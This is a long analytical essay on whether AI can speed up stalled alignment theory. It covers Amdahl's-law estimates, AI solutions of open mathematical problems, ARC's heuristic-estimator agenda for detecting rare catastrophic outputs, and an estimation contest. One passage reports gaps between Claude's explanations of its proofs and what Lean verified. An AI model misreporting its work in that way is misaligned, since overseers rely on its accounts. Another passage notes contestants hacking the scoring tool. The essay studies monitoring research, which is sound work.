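| Clear progress | Medium: Lean can check the theorems but not their bearing on real AI | Medium: people can measure an agent's worst-case reward, so far only in toy problems | Low: a theorem about a badly chosen definition looks like progress |
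| Divisibility | Medium: many consequences can be studied at once, but a practical version probably needs a new criterion first | Fairly high: handling changing state and handling unlimited outcomes look like separate projects | Low until someone finds the central definition |
| Short subproblems | High | High | Low for detecting abnormal mechanisms, higher for estimating rare outputs |
| Directness | Low: a theory of reasoning, several steps from any real system | Uncertain: a general theory of learning may be more than safety needs | High: aims at catching misleading reports |
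| Legibility | Low | Low | Medium |

Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism break up easily into small formal tasks, but a great many new theorems might bring them no closer to a working safety method. ARC's plan is closer to what a developer would want, but it gives AI systems much less to start on. If the open question is whether infra-Bayesian theory is useful for understanding large neural networks, an AI system could speed up the mathematics enormously and barely shorten the payoff lag.

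### Calculating the time that remains

A simple formula shows how much the slow parts matter. Suppose an idea needs T more years at the present pace. One stage makes up a share p of that time, and AI makes the stage s times faster. The stage then takes T × p / s years. Adding up all the stages gives the new total, and dividing T by the new total gives the overall speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + … + pₙ/sₙ)

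Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. The example below assumes 20 years of remaining work. Its shares and speeds are invented, except for the factor of two, which is Africa's guess for formalization.

| Remaining work | Sum of p/s | Time left | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% runs 100 times faster, 60% twice as fast | 0.004 + 0.300 = 0.304 | 6.1 years | 3.3 |
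| 95% runs 100 times faster, 5% twice as fast | 0.0095 + 0.025 = 0.0345 | 8 months | 29 |
| 40% runs 100 times faster, 60% gains nothing | 0.004 + 0.600 = 0.604 | 12 years | 1.7 |

In the first row, the part that AI speeds up a hundredfold takes less than a month of the 6.1 years, so speeding it up further would save less than a month. Making the other part four times as fast instead of twice as fast would save three years. In this example, a small improvement in formalization would therefore save far more time than better theorem provers, which would make almost no difference.

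The difference between 6.1 years and 8 months comes almost entirely from the share of the work that is slow, and nobody has measured that share for any stalled idea. ARC's plan for detecting abnormal mechanisms probably resembles the first or third row, because it still lacks a conjecture to prove. Infra-Bayesianism might resemble the second row if its definitions are the right ones. If they aren't, much of the formalization would have to be redone, and it would belong in a different row.

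The factor of 100 also applies only to proofs that AI can find. A model that solves an open problem in three hours of computing is working far more than 100 times faster than a person. But OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get results on 372, so the model produced nothing in that time on more than nine in ten. Any part of the proof work that AI fails at belongs with the slow stages. If a proof that AI couldn't find made up a tenth of the total time, and people took as long over it as before, it alone would take two years.

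### Do cheap proofs speed up formalization?

Faster proofs can also speed up the stage before them, because mathematicians test definitions by trying to prove things with them. The formula treats the stages as separate, so it misses this effect. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes guessing at lemmas, trying to prove them to discover why they are wrong, and refining the assumptions until the right definitions emerge.

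Almost all the difficulty of a theorem can be in the definitions. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, says one of his two best theorems takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. He left research before he had the courage to tidy up the preliminary sections, so he never submitted the paper.

Suppose half of formalization is proposing definitions and half is judging them. If AI makes proposing almost instant but doesn't speed up judging, formalization runs about twice as fast, which is Africa's guess. Now suppose half of the judging is working out what a definition implies, and AI can do this a hundred times faster too. Formalization would then run nearly four times faster than it does now. In the first row of the table, only 15% of the original work would be left at human speed, and the 20 years would shrink to about 3.2 instead of 6.1.

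AI could help with some of ARC's six desired properties for a heuristic estimator. For each proposed definition, it could search in parallel for a program that satisfies it and a proof that no such program exists. Researchers might then have learned within days that two of the properties conflict. The search would not have helped with the two informal properties.

A proof also can't show that a definition matches the original concern. *What comes with cheap math?* studies trust between logical inductors as a model of when people can trust AI. Its author could not confidently say that working with Claude was faster than doing the research the old way, and several times found large gaps between Claude's explanation and what Lean had verified. Even without such gaps, someone has to judge whether the explanation matches the intended idea, and whether the idea matches reality. The project also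 leaves out a lot, which Lean can't detect. For example, its reasoners take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which many decision theorists consider a mistake.

This account describes two months' work with models weaker than those available by December 2026, and the author felt that AI had passed a "tipping point" at which one could keep making progress. So it is better evidence of where the time goes than of how fast the work could be done. The author spent much of the time understanding results after the AI had produced them.

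Automated proofs may even deprive mathematicians of what they used to learn by struggling with a problem. Anderson thinks the hours of frustration are needed to understand a result properly, and a researcher who gets a finished proof from a model skips them. The model's failed attempts would be useful to someone looking for a better definition, but they aren't always published. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its results. A team that wants better definitions from automated proof would benefit from saving and reading the failed attempts.

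AI systems can also write formal problems directly. In the discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician reports that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety, in eight research agendas, while he was writing a survey for other mathematicians. He has published the problems for others to work on. This fits Africa's picture, in which AI supplies plenty of candidates and people have to choose among them. The shortage of precise questions may already be turning into a shortage of people who can tell which questions matter.

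### Steps that disappear and steps that appear

The formula also assumes that the list of remaining steps stays the same, but some steps may become unnecessary. If an AI system proved that no heuristic estimator could meet ARC's requirements, the proof would itself be a payoff, and nobody would have to build a toy version or test one on a real model. On a smaller scale, the theorem on logical induction's convergence rates similarly ruled out one way to make the algorithm practical.

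AI can also let a team test more definitions before choosing between them. A human team with twenty possible definitions has to pick one or two, because following each one through proofs and a toy program takes months. If AI did that work, the team could follow all twenty and choose after seeing the results. The choice would then depend less on foresight and more on evidence. It would still take judgement, particularly if several definitions did well on toy problems but would behave differently in a real model.

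But automation also creates work. Jones notes that researchers naturally add verification tasks when a mistake in one part could ruin the whole. If checking AI output adds a tenth of the original workload, and people do it at their old speed, it takes two extra years, so the 6.1 years in the first row become 8.1. Better checking tools would reduce this. Lean already does so for proofs, but people have no comparable tool for checking definitions.

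### Moving people to the slow stages

Amdahl's law doesn't account for people redirecting the effort they save. In Jones's economic model of research, a team spends its budget wherever it helps most, so money freed by automation goes to the tasks that still hold the project up. Suppose those tasks take 60% of the budget and AI does everything else at no cost. Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. With bottlenecks of the strength that Jones considers typical, his model gives 1/0.6², or about 2.8, because the saved money also pays for more human work on the remaining tasks. The 20 years would become about 7 instead of 12.

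A stalled theory probably couldn't use this extra help. The money has to go to people who are good at formalizing alignment problems, and there are few of them. If Soares is right that finding concepts is serial work, adding a second and third theorist to the same problem won't help much either. Having them work on rival definitions may help more, so that the field doesn't wait years to find out that one was wrong.

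Jones expects the largest gains in fields where thinking makes up nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics. Alignment theory is also such a field, so the limit on its speed-up depends on how much of the thinking AI can take over. In one of Jones's examples, extremely capable AI that takes over a quarter of researchers' tasks speeds up progress by at most a factor of four. If it takes over nine-tenths, the maximum is a factor of 225.

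Africa thought formalization could change suddenly, most likely because of a new way to check claims about alignment. He imagined a tool that quickly turns a formal definition into predictions that people can test on a model. With it, a researcher could reject a bad definition of deceptive alignment after an afternoon of experiments, much as a mathematician rejects a bad lemma when its proof fails. If such tools made formalization ten times faster instead of twice as fast, the 6.1 years in the first row would fall to about 1.3.

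## What happened when AI was set on long-open mathematical problems?

Most of the speeds in those calculations were guesses. Real figures now exist for one stage, mathematical proof, because companies and amateurs spent 2026 giving AI systems problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How many famous problems fell

The broadest measure comes from djbinder, who ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. Mathematicians and AI systems between them solved 32 in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year brought more than four. The pace rose about seventyfold, from less than one a year to a rate of 64 a year.

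Ranking problems by mentions favors famous ones, which attract the most AI effort and have the largest literature for a model to draw on, so 32% probably overstates the chances for an obscure problem. The wave of results also includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance. Even so, it is hard to see what other than AI could explain a change of that size.

djbinder also looked at the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might need only a clever search, and found no support for it. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

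Of the problems that were solved, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, had been open the longest. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859, and Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude 167 years later, in November 2026. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct its ideas for themselves.

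### The Erdős problems

The Riemann hypothesis came late in the AI work on open problems. Much of the earlier work used problems posed by Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom had collected and tidied up on his website. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

In December 2025 two friends, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. The model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they began to suggest that the problems were easier than they were. On the morning of 25 December Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which is about sums of sets of integers, and described it as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had already settled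 the question in a 1977 paper.

Problem 333 was not an isolated case. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. Gemini solved four, and for nine more it found solutions that had existed for years without anyone updating the site. Around this time, Scientific American described language models as unrivalled at searching the mathematical literature but still nowhere near solving major open problems.

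That second judgement lasted only a few months. On 4 January Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof. In May a separate DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent attempted only problems already written in formal logic. On 20 May OpenAI announced a counterexample to the 1946 unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's best-known problems, and the mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

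An old paper might also contain the answer to a stalled alignment idea. Alignment is a young and small field, so its own literature probably holds few such answers, and neighbouring fields are more likely to have them. For example, infra-Bayesianism uses sets of probability distributions similar to older ones that statisticians study as imprecise probability. A literature search takes little effort, so it makes sense to run one before asking an AI system to prove anything.

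### OpenAI's release of 6 October

The largest single test was OpenAI's October release, which reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. It came out on 6 October as 722 papers, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). According to Leech and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The results cover 90 of 500 leading open problems on a list ranked by AI systems. Only 21% are counterexamples, close to djbinder's figure.

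Grossman (2026) reports in *Mathslopapocalypse* that within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and revised 14 more. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on that scale normal at the frontier of mathematics. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". Aaronson noted that by 20 November no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, but several without one had.

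People did surprisingly little while the problems were being solved. Most results came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Anderson describes the usual method as giving a model a link to the problem, perhaps with some words of encouragement, and waiting an hour or two. But a short prompt can depend on a lot of expertise. People chose the problems, trained the model and judged the output, and in most cases a mathematician had worked out exactly what to ask long before.

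### Success rates and costs

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took three hours of computing, measured in hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid subscription. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, into $100 to $1,000, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts. The model's success rate was 9.3%, so if a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. On the same assumption, each of the roughly 234 full solutions, or one in seventeen attempts, cost $1,700 to $17,000, and the whole exercise would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

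These figures are rough because the model may have spent longer on problems it failed to solve, and OpenAI says at least one of the biggest results, described below, did not come from the standard procedure.

Published costs for other results are also uncertain. In August OpenAI released ten results from an early version of its Astra model, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. The wording suggests $2,000 for all ten, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, takes it as the price of each. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without success. The newsletter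 Understanding AI guessed at the time that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

The few efforts with a known number of attempts can be compared directly.

| Effort | Problems tried | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős conjectures | 4, plus 9 old solutions found | 0.6%, or 1.9% with the old solutions |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems in formal logic | 9 | 2.5% |
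| FrontierMath's open problems, all AI systems to August 2026 | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372, about 234 of them fully | 9.3%, or 5.9% for full solutions |

The rates rise steadily, but the problems differ from row to row, so the increase could reflect better models, easier problems or both. The mathematician Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI had not shared how it selected its problems. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the 9.3% rate would apply to a new problem from a field the model had not tried.

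The AI-ranked list of 500 famous problems yielded 90 results, or 18%, about twice the overall rate. Either well-studied problems were easier for the model, or OpenAI's choice of the other 3,500 included many hopeless ones.

### Retrieval, recombination and new technique

How the AI systems got their answers matters a good deal for stalled ideas. An idea that lacks only a known fact or a tool from a neighbouring field is in a much better position than one that needs a new concept.

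The nine forgotten Erdős solutions that Gemini found are plain retrieval.

Much of the rest seems to come from recombination, the use of known methods in a new place. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a manifold (a space that looks flat at close range) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He and a co-author used it in a paper about curvature. He wrote in the Proofs and Prompts collection that he then found the same trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative.

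The unit distance result is a similar case. The question is how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's model answered it with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within weeks, mathematicians improved the result, and Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove one version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

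Clear examples of new technique are harder to find. The strongest candidate is a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis from OpenAI's October release. The Riemann zeta function is a formula whose zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how regularly the primes are spaced. All the zeros whose position is in doubt lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the hypothesis places them on its centre line. Until October, nobody could exclude them from any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver at the edge. OpenAI's 199-page paper excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side, using a new sieve, which is a method of counting numbers by filtering out the unwanted ones. But the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues doubt that it is very original. If the result does count as new technique, it was built from existing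 methods, as much human mathematics is.

Another October result may be closer to the situation of a stalled idea. The question was whether any procedure can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by adding and multiplying, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists for solutions in whole numbers. The version for fractions stayed open for another half century because the natural route needed a certain kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof works without defining the whole numbers at all, and relies on two other new results from the same release.

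People trying to define a heuristic estimator might hope for something similar. The comparison is imperfect because part of ARC's question is still undefined, while the question about fractions was always precise and only the method for answering it was undefined.

### Discovery outside mathematics

Other fields have used AI systems too, with widely varying results. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note apparently from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, plotted many public records of discovery and looked for a change of slope around January 2026.

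Software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit, showed the sharpest rise. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August, of which AI had found at least 18. Microsoft's annual rate was about two and a half times that of 2025. Recorded exploitation grew much more slowly. By one firm's count, newly exploited flaws rose 10% in the first half of 2026, while reported flaws rose 45%. This is probably partly because attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw after it is disclosed. At some projects, many of the new finds were also minor.

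In optimization, which means making a program or method more efficient, the note found no clear acceleration in any of seven series. Stockfish, the open-source chess engine, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in pace. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI's five contributions account for a small share of the progress. Commercial software for scheduling and planning problems did not improve faster either. Its latest annual gain was 0.6%, and none of its release announcements credited AI.

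The August note rated mathematics in between, with AI likely speeding up progress by an amount that was hard to measure. It counted only three problems from five well-known lists as solved with AI in 2026, and called this weak evidence. Later results have made those figures out of date. The Riemann hypothesis alone is on three of the lists, including the Millennium Prize Problems, only one of which the note recorded as solved.

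One of the seven optimization series has also changed. The matrix multiplication exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. In August the best proved bound was 2.371339, and the six improvements since 2010 had lowered it by a total of 0.0024. OpenAI's October release includes a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, which lowers the bound by about 0.12, fifty times as much as the previous six improvements combined. The jump is notable because it came in the only series whose record is a theorem. In the other six, the record is a working program or the best answer a program has found.

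In these series, progress on chess engine ratings and training times did not speed up, even though a machine can easily check both. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of what happened in mathematics, that AI moves fast wherever a machine can check the answer.

The note suggests several possible reasons for the differences between fields. People may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities. Some kinds of discovery may be harder for language models, or the records may be poor. Companies may also keep their efficiency gains to themselves. OpenAI, for instance, credited one of its models with making text generation over 15% more efficient inside the company. Anthropic limits how far its public model Claude Fable 5 will help people develop frontier language models, which would hold back some public progress.

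In alignment research, looking for inputs that make a model misbehave is much like looking for vulnerabilities, since a successful attack shows that the flaw exists. Training a model to be slightly more honest on a benchmark is closer to optimization. The stalled theoretical ideas most resemble mathematics, at least where they have reached the stage of theorems.

### How far the comparison with alignment goes

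Nearly every problem in these counts had a precise statement before an AI system worked on it. OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis takes nine lines to state in Lean, using the standard library's definition of the zeta function. Each open problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection comes with a program that can check any proposed answer. ARC's plan for detecting abnormal mechanisms has neither a precise statement nor a checker, so the record in mathematics is poor evidence about how long that plan will take.

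For the ideas that do have theorems, the benefit of faster proofs depends on whether proofs are what is still missing. Faster proofs do little to shorten the remaining lag for logical induction, whose proofs were complete in 2016. Infra-Bayesianism has more to gain, because extending it to more general agents should require new theorems, many of which people can already state.

The models also had a large body of earlier mathematics to recombine. Thousands of people had written partial results on the Riemann hypothesis over more than a century and a half, in a common language. The literature on heuristic estimators dates from 2022 and comes mostly from one small organisation. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the unit distance proof shows that useful tools can come from distant areas of mathematics, but a model working on a young theory still has fewer failed attempts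 and partly developed methods to start from.

Solving a problem also doesn't immediately produce the practical benefits that alignment needs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly, but the improvement is so slight that he does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. He expects practical value to follow once people understand the ideas, as it has from earlier mathematics, but an agenda meant to make AI systems safer within a few years would need results sooner than that.

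OpenAI could pose 4,000 problems and publish whichever ones its model solved, but a stalled alignment idea usually needs one particular theorem, and a one-in-eleven chance of getting it is a poor basis for a plan. The odds improve if researchers can state the same concern in several ways and a result on any one of them would be enough. With ten such statements, each with an independent 9.3% chance, the probability that at least one yields a result is 1 − 0.907¹⁰, or about 62%. The true figure would be lower, because ten versions of one concern would often fail for the same reason. Still, at Leech and colleagues' prices, the ten attempts would cost about $1,000 to $10,000 in computing, far less than the months of skilled work needed to write the ten statements.

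## Has AI already moved any stalled alignment work?

On 4 December 2026 ARC reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture on which ARC's staff and visitors had spent about a person-year. The conjecture grew out of ARC's search for heuristic estimators. ARC narrowed its goal in 2025, and its work since then helps explain what the model changed.

### Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

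The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate a neural network's average behavior from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at least as accurately as anyone could by running the network on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why this matters for safety. Suppose a developer has a detector that marks each output of an AI system as catastrophic or harmless, and wants to train the system until catastrophes almost never happen. If one output in 10¹⁸ is catastrophic, the developer needs about 10¹⁸ random runs to measure that rate. But suppose an analysis of the system shows that a catastrophe requires three independent events to happen together, each of which happens once in a million runs. The developer can then measure each event's probability with about a million runs and multiply the three probabilities, using about three million runs in total.

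Real networks will have far messier structure than this. ARC expects that the explanation of a network could be as large as the network and as hard for a person to read, so an algorithm would have to use it.

The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that such an algorithm exists for any type of network. This estimator would take the weights, a short explanation of their structure and a tolerance ε, and meet three conditions.

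1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the error to expect from 1/ε² random runs.
3. It is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the average from the network's structure and does not infer it from examples.

As stated, the goal allows an explanation that simply contains the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to handle a randomly chosen version of the question each time, so that a short explanation can't list all the answers. ARC aims only to match sampling, because some networks contain randomness that no explanation can shorten. It hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

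Nobody has a formal definition of "mechanistic". The working rule at the Alignment Research Center is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Its researchers illustrate the rule with the task of estimating an average score over every whole number up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion). A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three and scores −1.

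If a sampler checks 1,000 of the numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, its estimate of the average is 0.04. A mechanistic estimator assumes that the two scores are about equally common and that one number's score is no guide to another's. Its estimate therefore starts at zero, and the 1,000 checked numbers change only their own part of the total, which gives 40 divided by 1.07 billion, or about 0.00000004. If the scores really behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is off by roughly that much, while the sampler's is typically off by about 0.03.

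The mechanistic answer depends on its assumptions. ARC noted in June 2026 that mathematicians had proved the first one and that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open. The hypothesis was proved in November. Strictly, it shows that the scores cancel out about as well as coin tosses would, which is all this estimate needs. But ARC's method doesn't depend on such proofs. If an assumption fails, ARC expects the failure to have a reason that someone could state and give to the estimator as advice.

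ARC's researchers attributed their fast progress in 2025 to a goal that let them check by experiment or proof whether a method was good enough. They did not credit AI. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's account of a two-week visit, describes days of arguing with colleagues at a whiteboard over combinatorics problems.

The results so far concern networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a method for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and sets negative results to zero. The method starts with statistics of the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and uses the weights to calculate roughly what those statistics will be after each layer in turn. For wide networks it is more accurate than sampling, and it never runs the network.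 *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes related methods for several other random problems. Hilton compares the whole plan to a proof by induction, in which untrained networks are part of the base case and following what each step of training adds is the inductive step. He expects the inductive step to be much harder.

The plan for making a powerful AI system safe also needs parts that have hardly begun. ARC's researchers described their state in June 2026.

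| What the plan needs | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators for many kinds of network | Several work, for random networks and similar problems |
| A way to notice structure as training adds it, and to turn it into advice | ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example |
| A way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot | ARC has done little, but the problem has become a set of bounded technical questions |
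| A precise account of what good behaviour is | The most neglected part |
| Detection of outputs that look good for the wrong reasons (optional) | Mostly on hold |

### The conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved

ARC had no definition of "mechanistic", so it could not just ask a theorem prover for a mechanistic estimator. It looked for a formal property that could stand in for the word. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened.

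The squared error of random sampling is proportional to 1/n after n runs. Adding up the errors after one run, two runs, three runs and so on gives a total proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, though very slowly. The series passes 14 after a million runs and 21 after a billion. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator for which this total, the *cumulative squared error*, stays finite. That requires the error to shrink slightly faster than 1/n, by something like a logarithmic factor.

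Such a small advantage is of little use in itself. But having a finite total is a formal property, and AI systems can work with formal properties much more easily than informal ones. If the conjecture had been true, ARC might have found mechanistic estimators just by having AI systems search for estimators with finite totals.

Over about six months, ARC's researchers found estimators with finite totals for several problems, including estimating what fraction of true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logical formula. They were about to release a paper when the model found a counterexample to the general conjecture and a disproof, in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. Two people at OpenAI helped produce the result. The counterexample is a computation with many layers, each of which maps every possible state to a random state. Its output depends on which half of the states the input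 ends up in.

The disproof has passed a check in Lean. ARC's researchers also studied it until they were confident that it shows a fundamental obstacle and doesn't exploit a loophole in their wording. They have not written a proper exposition, because the result mostly ended their interest in the question. They released their paper in roughly its original form, with a short summary of the counterexample that GPT-6 Astra wrote. The same model can readily rebuild a counterexample from that summary. The model disproved only a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator looks up values of a random function. Hilton and colleagues think the version about computing time is very likely false too, though a proof may need an assumption about which computations are hard.

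The disproof counts as a payoff because ARC has stopped prioritizing this line of research. The payoff is small, though, because the conjecture was only months old and was one route to a definition within a larger agenda. Hilton and colleagues treat the counterexample as only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle itself.

The ARC researchers call the person-year a strategic mistake, even judged by what they knew at the time, mainly because they put so much work into a formal problem that AI systems would predictably have a good chance of solving before long. They have since moved towards conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, which is close to what Nesov's steering premise recommends.

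However, the advice to leave the proofs to AI applies only to problems that have been stated precisely, and most of the entries in the table above haven't been. Somebody had to think of cumulative squared error and state the conjecture before a model could refute it, and part of the person-year presumably went into that. ARC could have written the conjecture down, tried the easy cases, and then worked on something else for a few months until a model could attempt the rest.

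An earlier guess was that fast proofs could speed up formalization by revealing what a definition implies. Here a model did reveal what a proposed stand-in for "mechanistic" implies, and the stand-in failed. People had found another flaw themselves, which is that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random inputs with evenly spread ones, often beat random sampling in the required way but are not mechanistic. So even if the conjecture had been true, a search for estimators with finite totals would have turned up some that are not mechanistic. ARC still sometimes finds the property a helpful target to give AI systems. It has no better replacement for the missing definition, and the counterexample has made ARC less hopeful that a simple one exists.

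### ARC's estimation contest

In mid-2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also launched a contest open to anyone and encouraged contestants to use language models. In the task, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random multilayer perceptron and estimates its average output, using a limited number of arithmetic operations. Programs with lower error score better. One motive ARC gave for the contest was that some of its core problems now seemed open to progress through steady improvement of a well-defined score. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

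The contest's results so far don't support that. In a warm-up round on eight-layer networks, the best entries were variants of ARC's own method. For Phase 1, which ran until the end of July, the organisers raised the depth to 32 layers. The best methods in that phase tended to be variations on sampling, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), an announcement from AIcrowd, the company that hosted the contest. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give methods like ARC's a better chance. Entries closed on 17 October.

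*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the published methods written with help from a language model, reports that several leading entries ran the network on a fixed set of 66,048 directions, rotated as a whole at random. A construction from coding theory spreads these directions very evenly. The expected error is about a third lower than with the same number of random directions taken in opposite pairs. One contestant proved that, for idealised networks of unlimited width, no other fixed set of that size with nonnegative weights could improve on this one by more than about 0.02%. This kind of sampling is therefore near its limit.

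The mechanistic methods improved too. One team used algebra from cosmology to track higher-order statistics with little computation. At the 32nd layer, its method's error was 77% lower than that of the version of ARC's method that tracks statistics up to third order, but still about eight times that of the best evenly spread sampling. Another contestant tested the limit of methods that estimate averages and correlations at every layer by replacing the estimates with the true values. The result would have placed only about fifth on the public leaderboard.

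This is mixed news for ARC. Within weeks, and for modest prize money, the contest produced at least one better mechanistic estimator and some theorems about how well sampling can do. But mechanistic estimators did worse than clever sampling on deep networks of ordinary width, where ARC already knew its methods broke down. The matching sampling principle could still be true, because it concerns the best possible estimator, which may not have been found yet.

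It is unclear how much of the work language models did. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) ask contestants to disclose what models wrote and to label any explanation they haven't validated as guesswork. ARC reserved separate prizes, of $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, for ideas that improve its understanding. For these, it was less interested in methods that rely on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code optimised by a language model. Those methods all do well on a leaderboard, so scores diverged almost immediately from the insight ARC wanted.

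ARC had warned at the start that contestants could hack the tool that counted arithmetic operations. According to jamesrahenry, a final rescoring of Phase 1 removed two entries from the very front of the leaderboard, whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain. For Phase 2, the organisers banned all computation outside the counting tool, which they had allowed with a penalty in Phase 1.

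### Trust between logical inductors

Logical induction has moved in a different way, in a project that Anson Berns has been running with a collaborator, who wrote *What comes with cheap math?* The two want to know when people can justifiably trust an AI system that may come to know more than those people do.

A logical inductor's beliefs improve as it has more time to think, so the project uses logical induction to model both human scientific and philosophical progress and AI systems that get better over time. Mathematicians can then study trust between people and AI as a relation between inductors. The same model could help to show when recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, would go well or badly. Another stated motive is to work out how people should give an AI system feedback on moral questions when they are unsure of the answers themselves.

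The definition of trust comes from a philosophy paper called *Deference Done Better*. A person defers to an expert, in the paper's sense, if they would rather make any decision using the expert's opinions than their own. Suppose a person thinks a new drug has a 60% chance of being safe and is about to learn an AI system's estimate. The person defers to the system if, before seeing its estimate, they would rather use that estimate than their own to decide whether to take the drug, how much to bet on its safety, or anything else that depends on whether it is safe. This is more demanding than believing that the system is usually right, because a system that is usually right could still be badly wrong when the stakes are highest.

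The project carries that paper's results over to logical induction, which gives an abstract test of whether an AI system deserves trust. The two collaborators then check whether specific proposals for trustworthy systems pass. Berns has concentrated on showing that proposals fail, and the author on showing that some pass.

Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the detailed mathematics, and the author used GPT-5.5 a little for second opinions. The author asks Claude to verify everything in Lean, but had not yet read the Lean proofs, or even the theorem statements, when describing the work. Instead, the author asks the AI how the formal proof went and whether it covers what the written explanation claims, then reads the written proof as one would a mathematics paper. The two collaborators talk weekly and exchange their raw AI conversations, so that each can generate a summary of the parts they care about.

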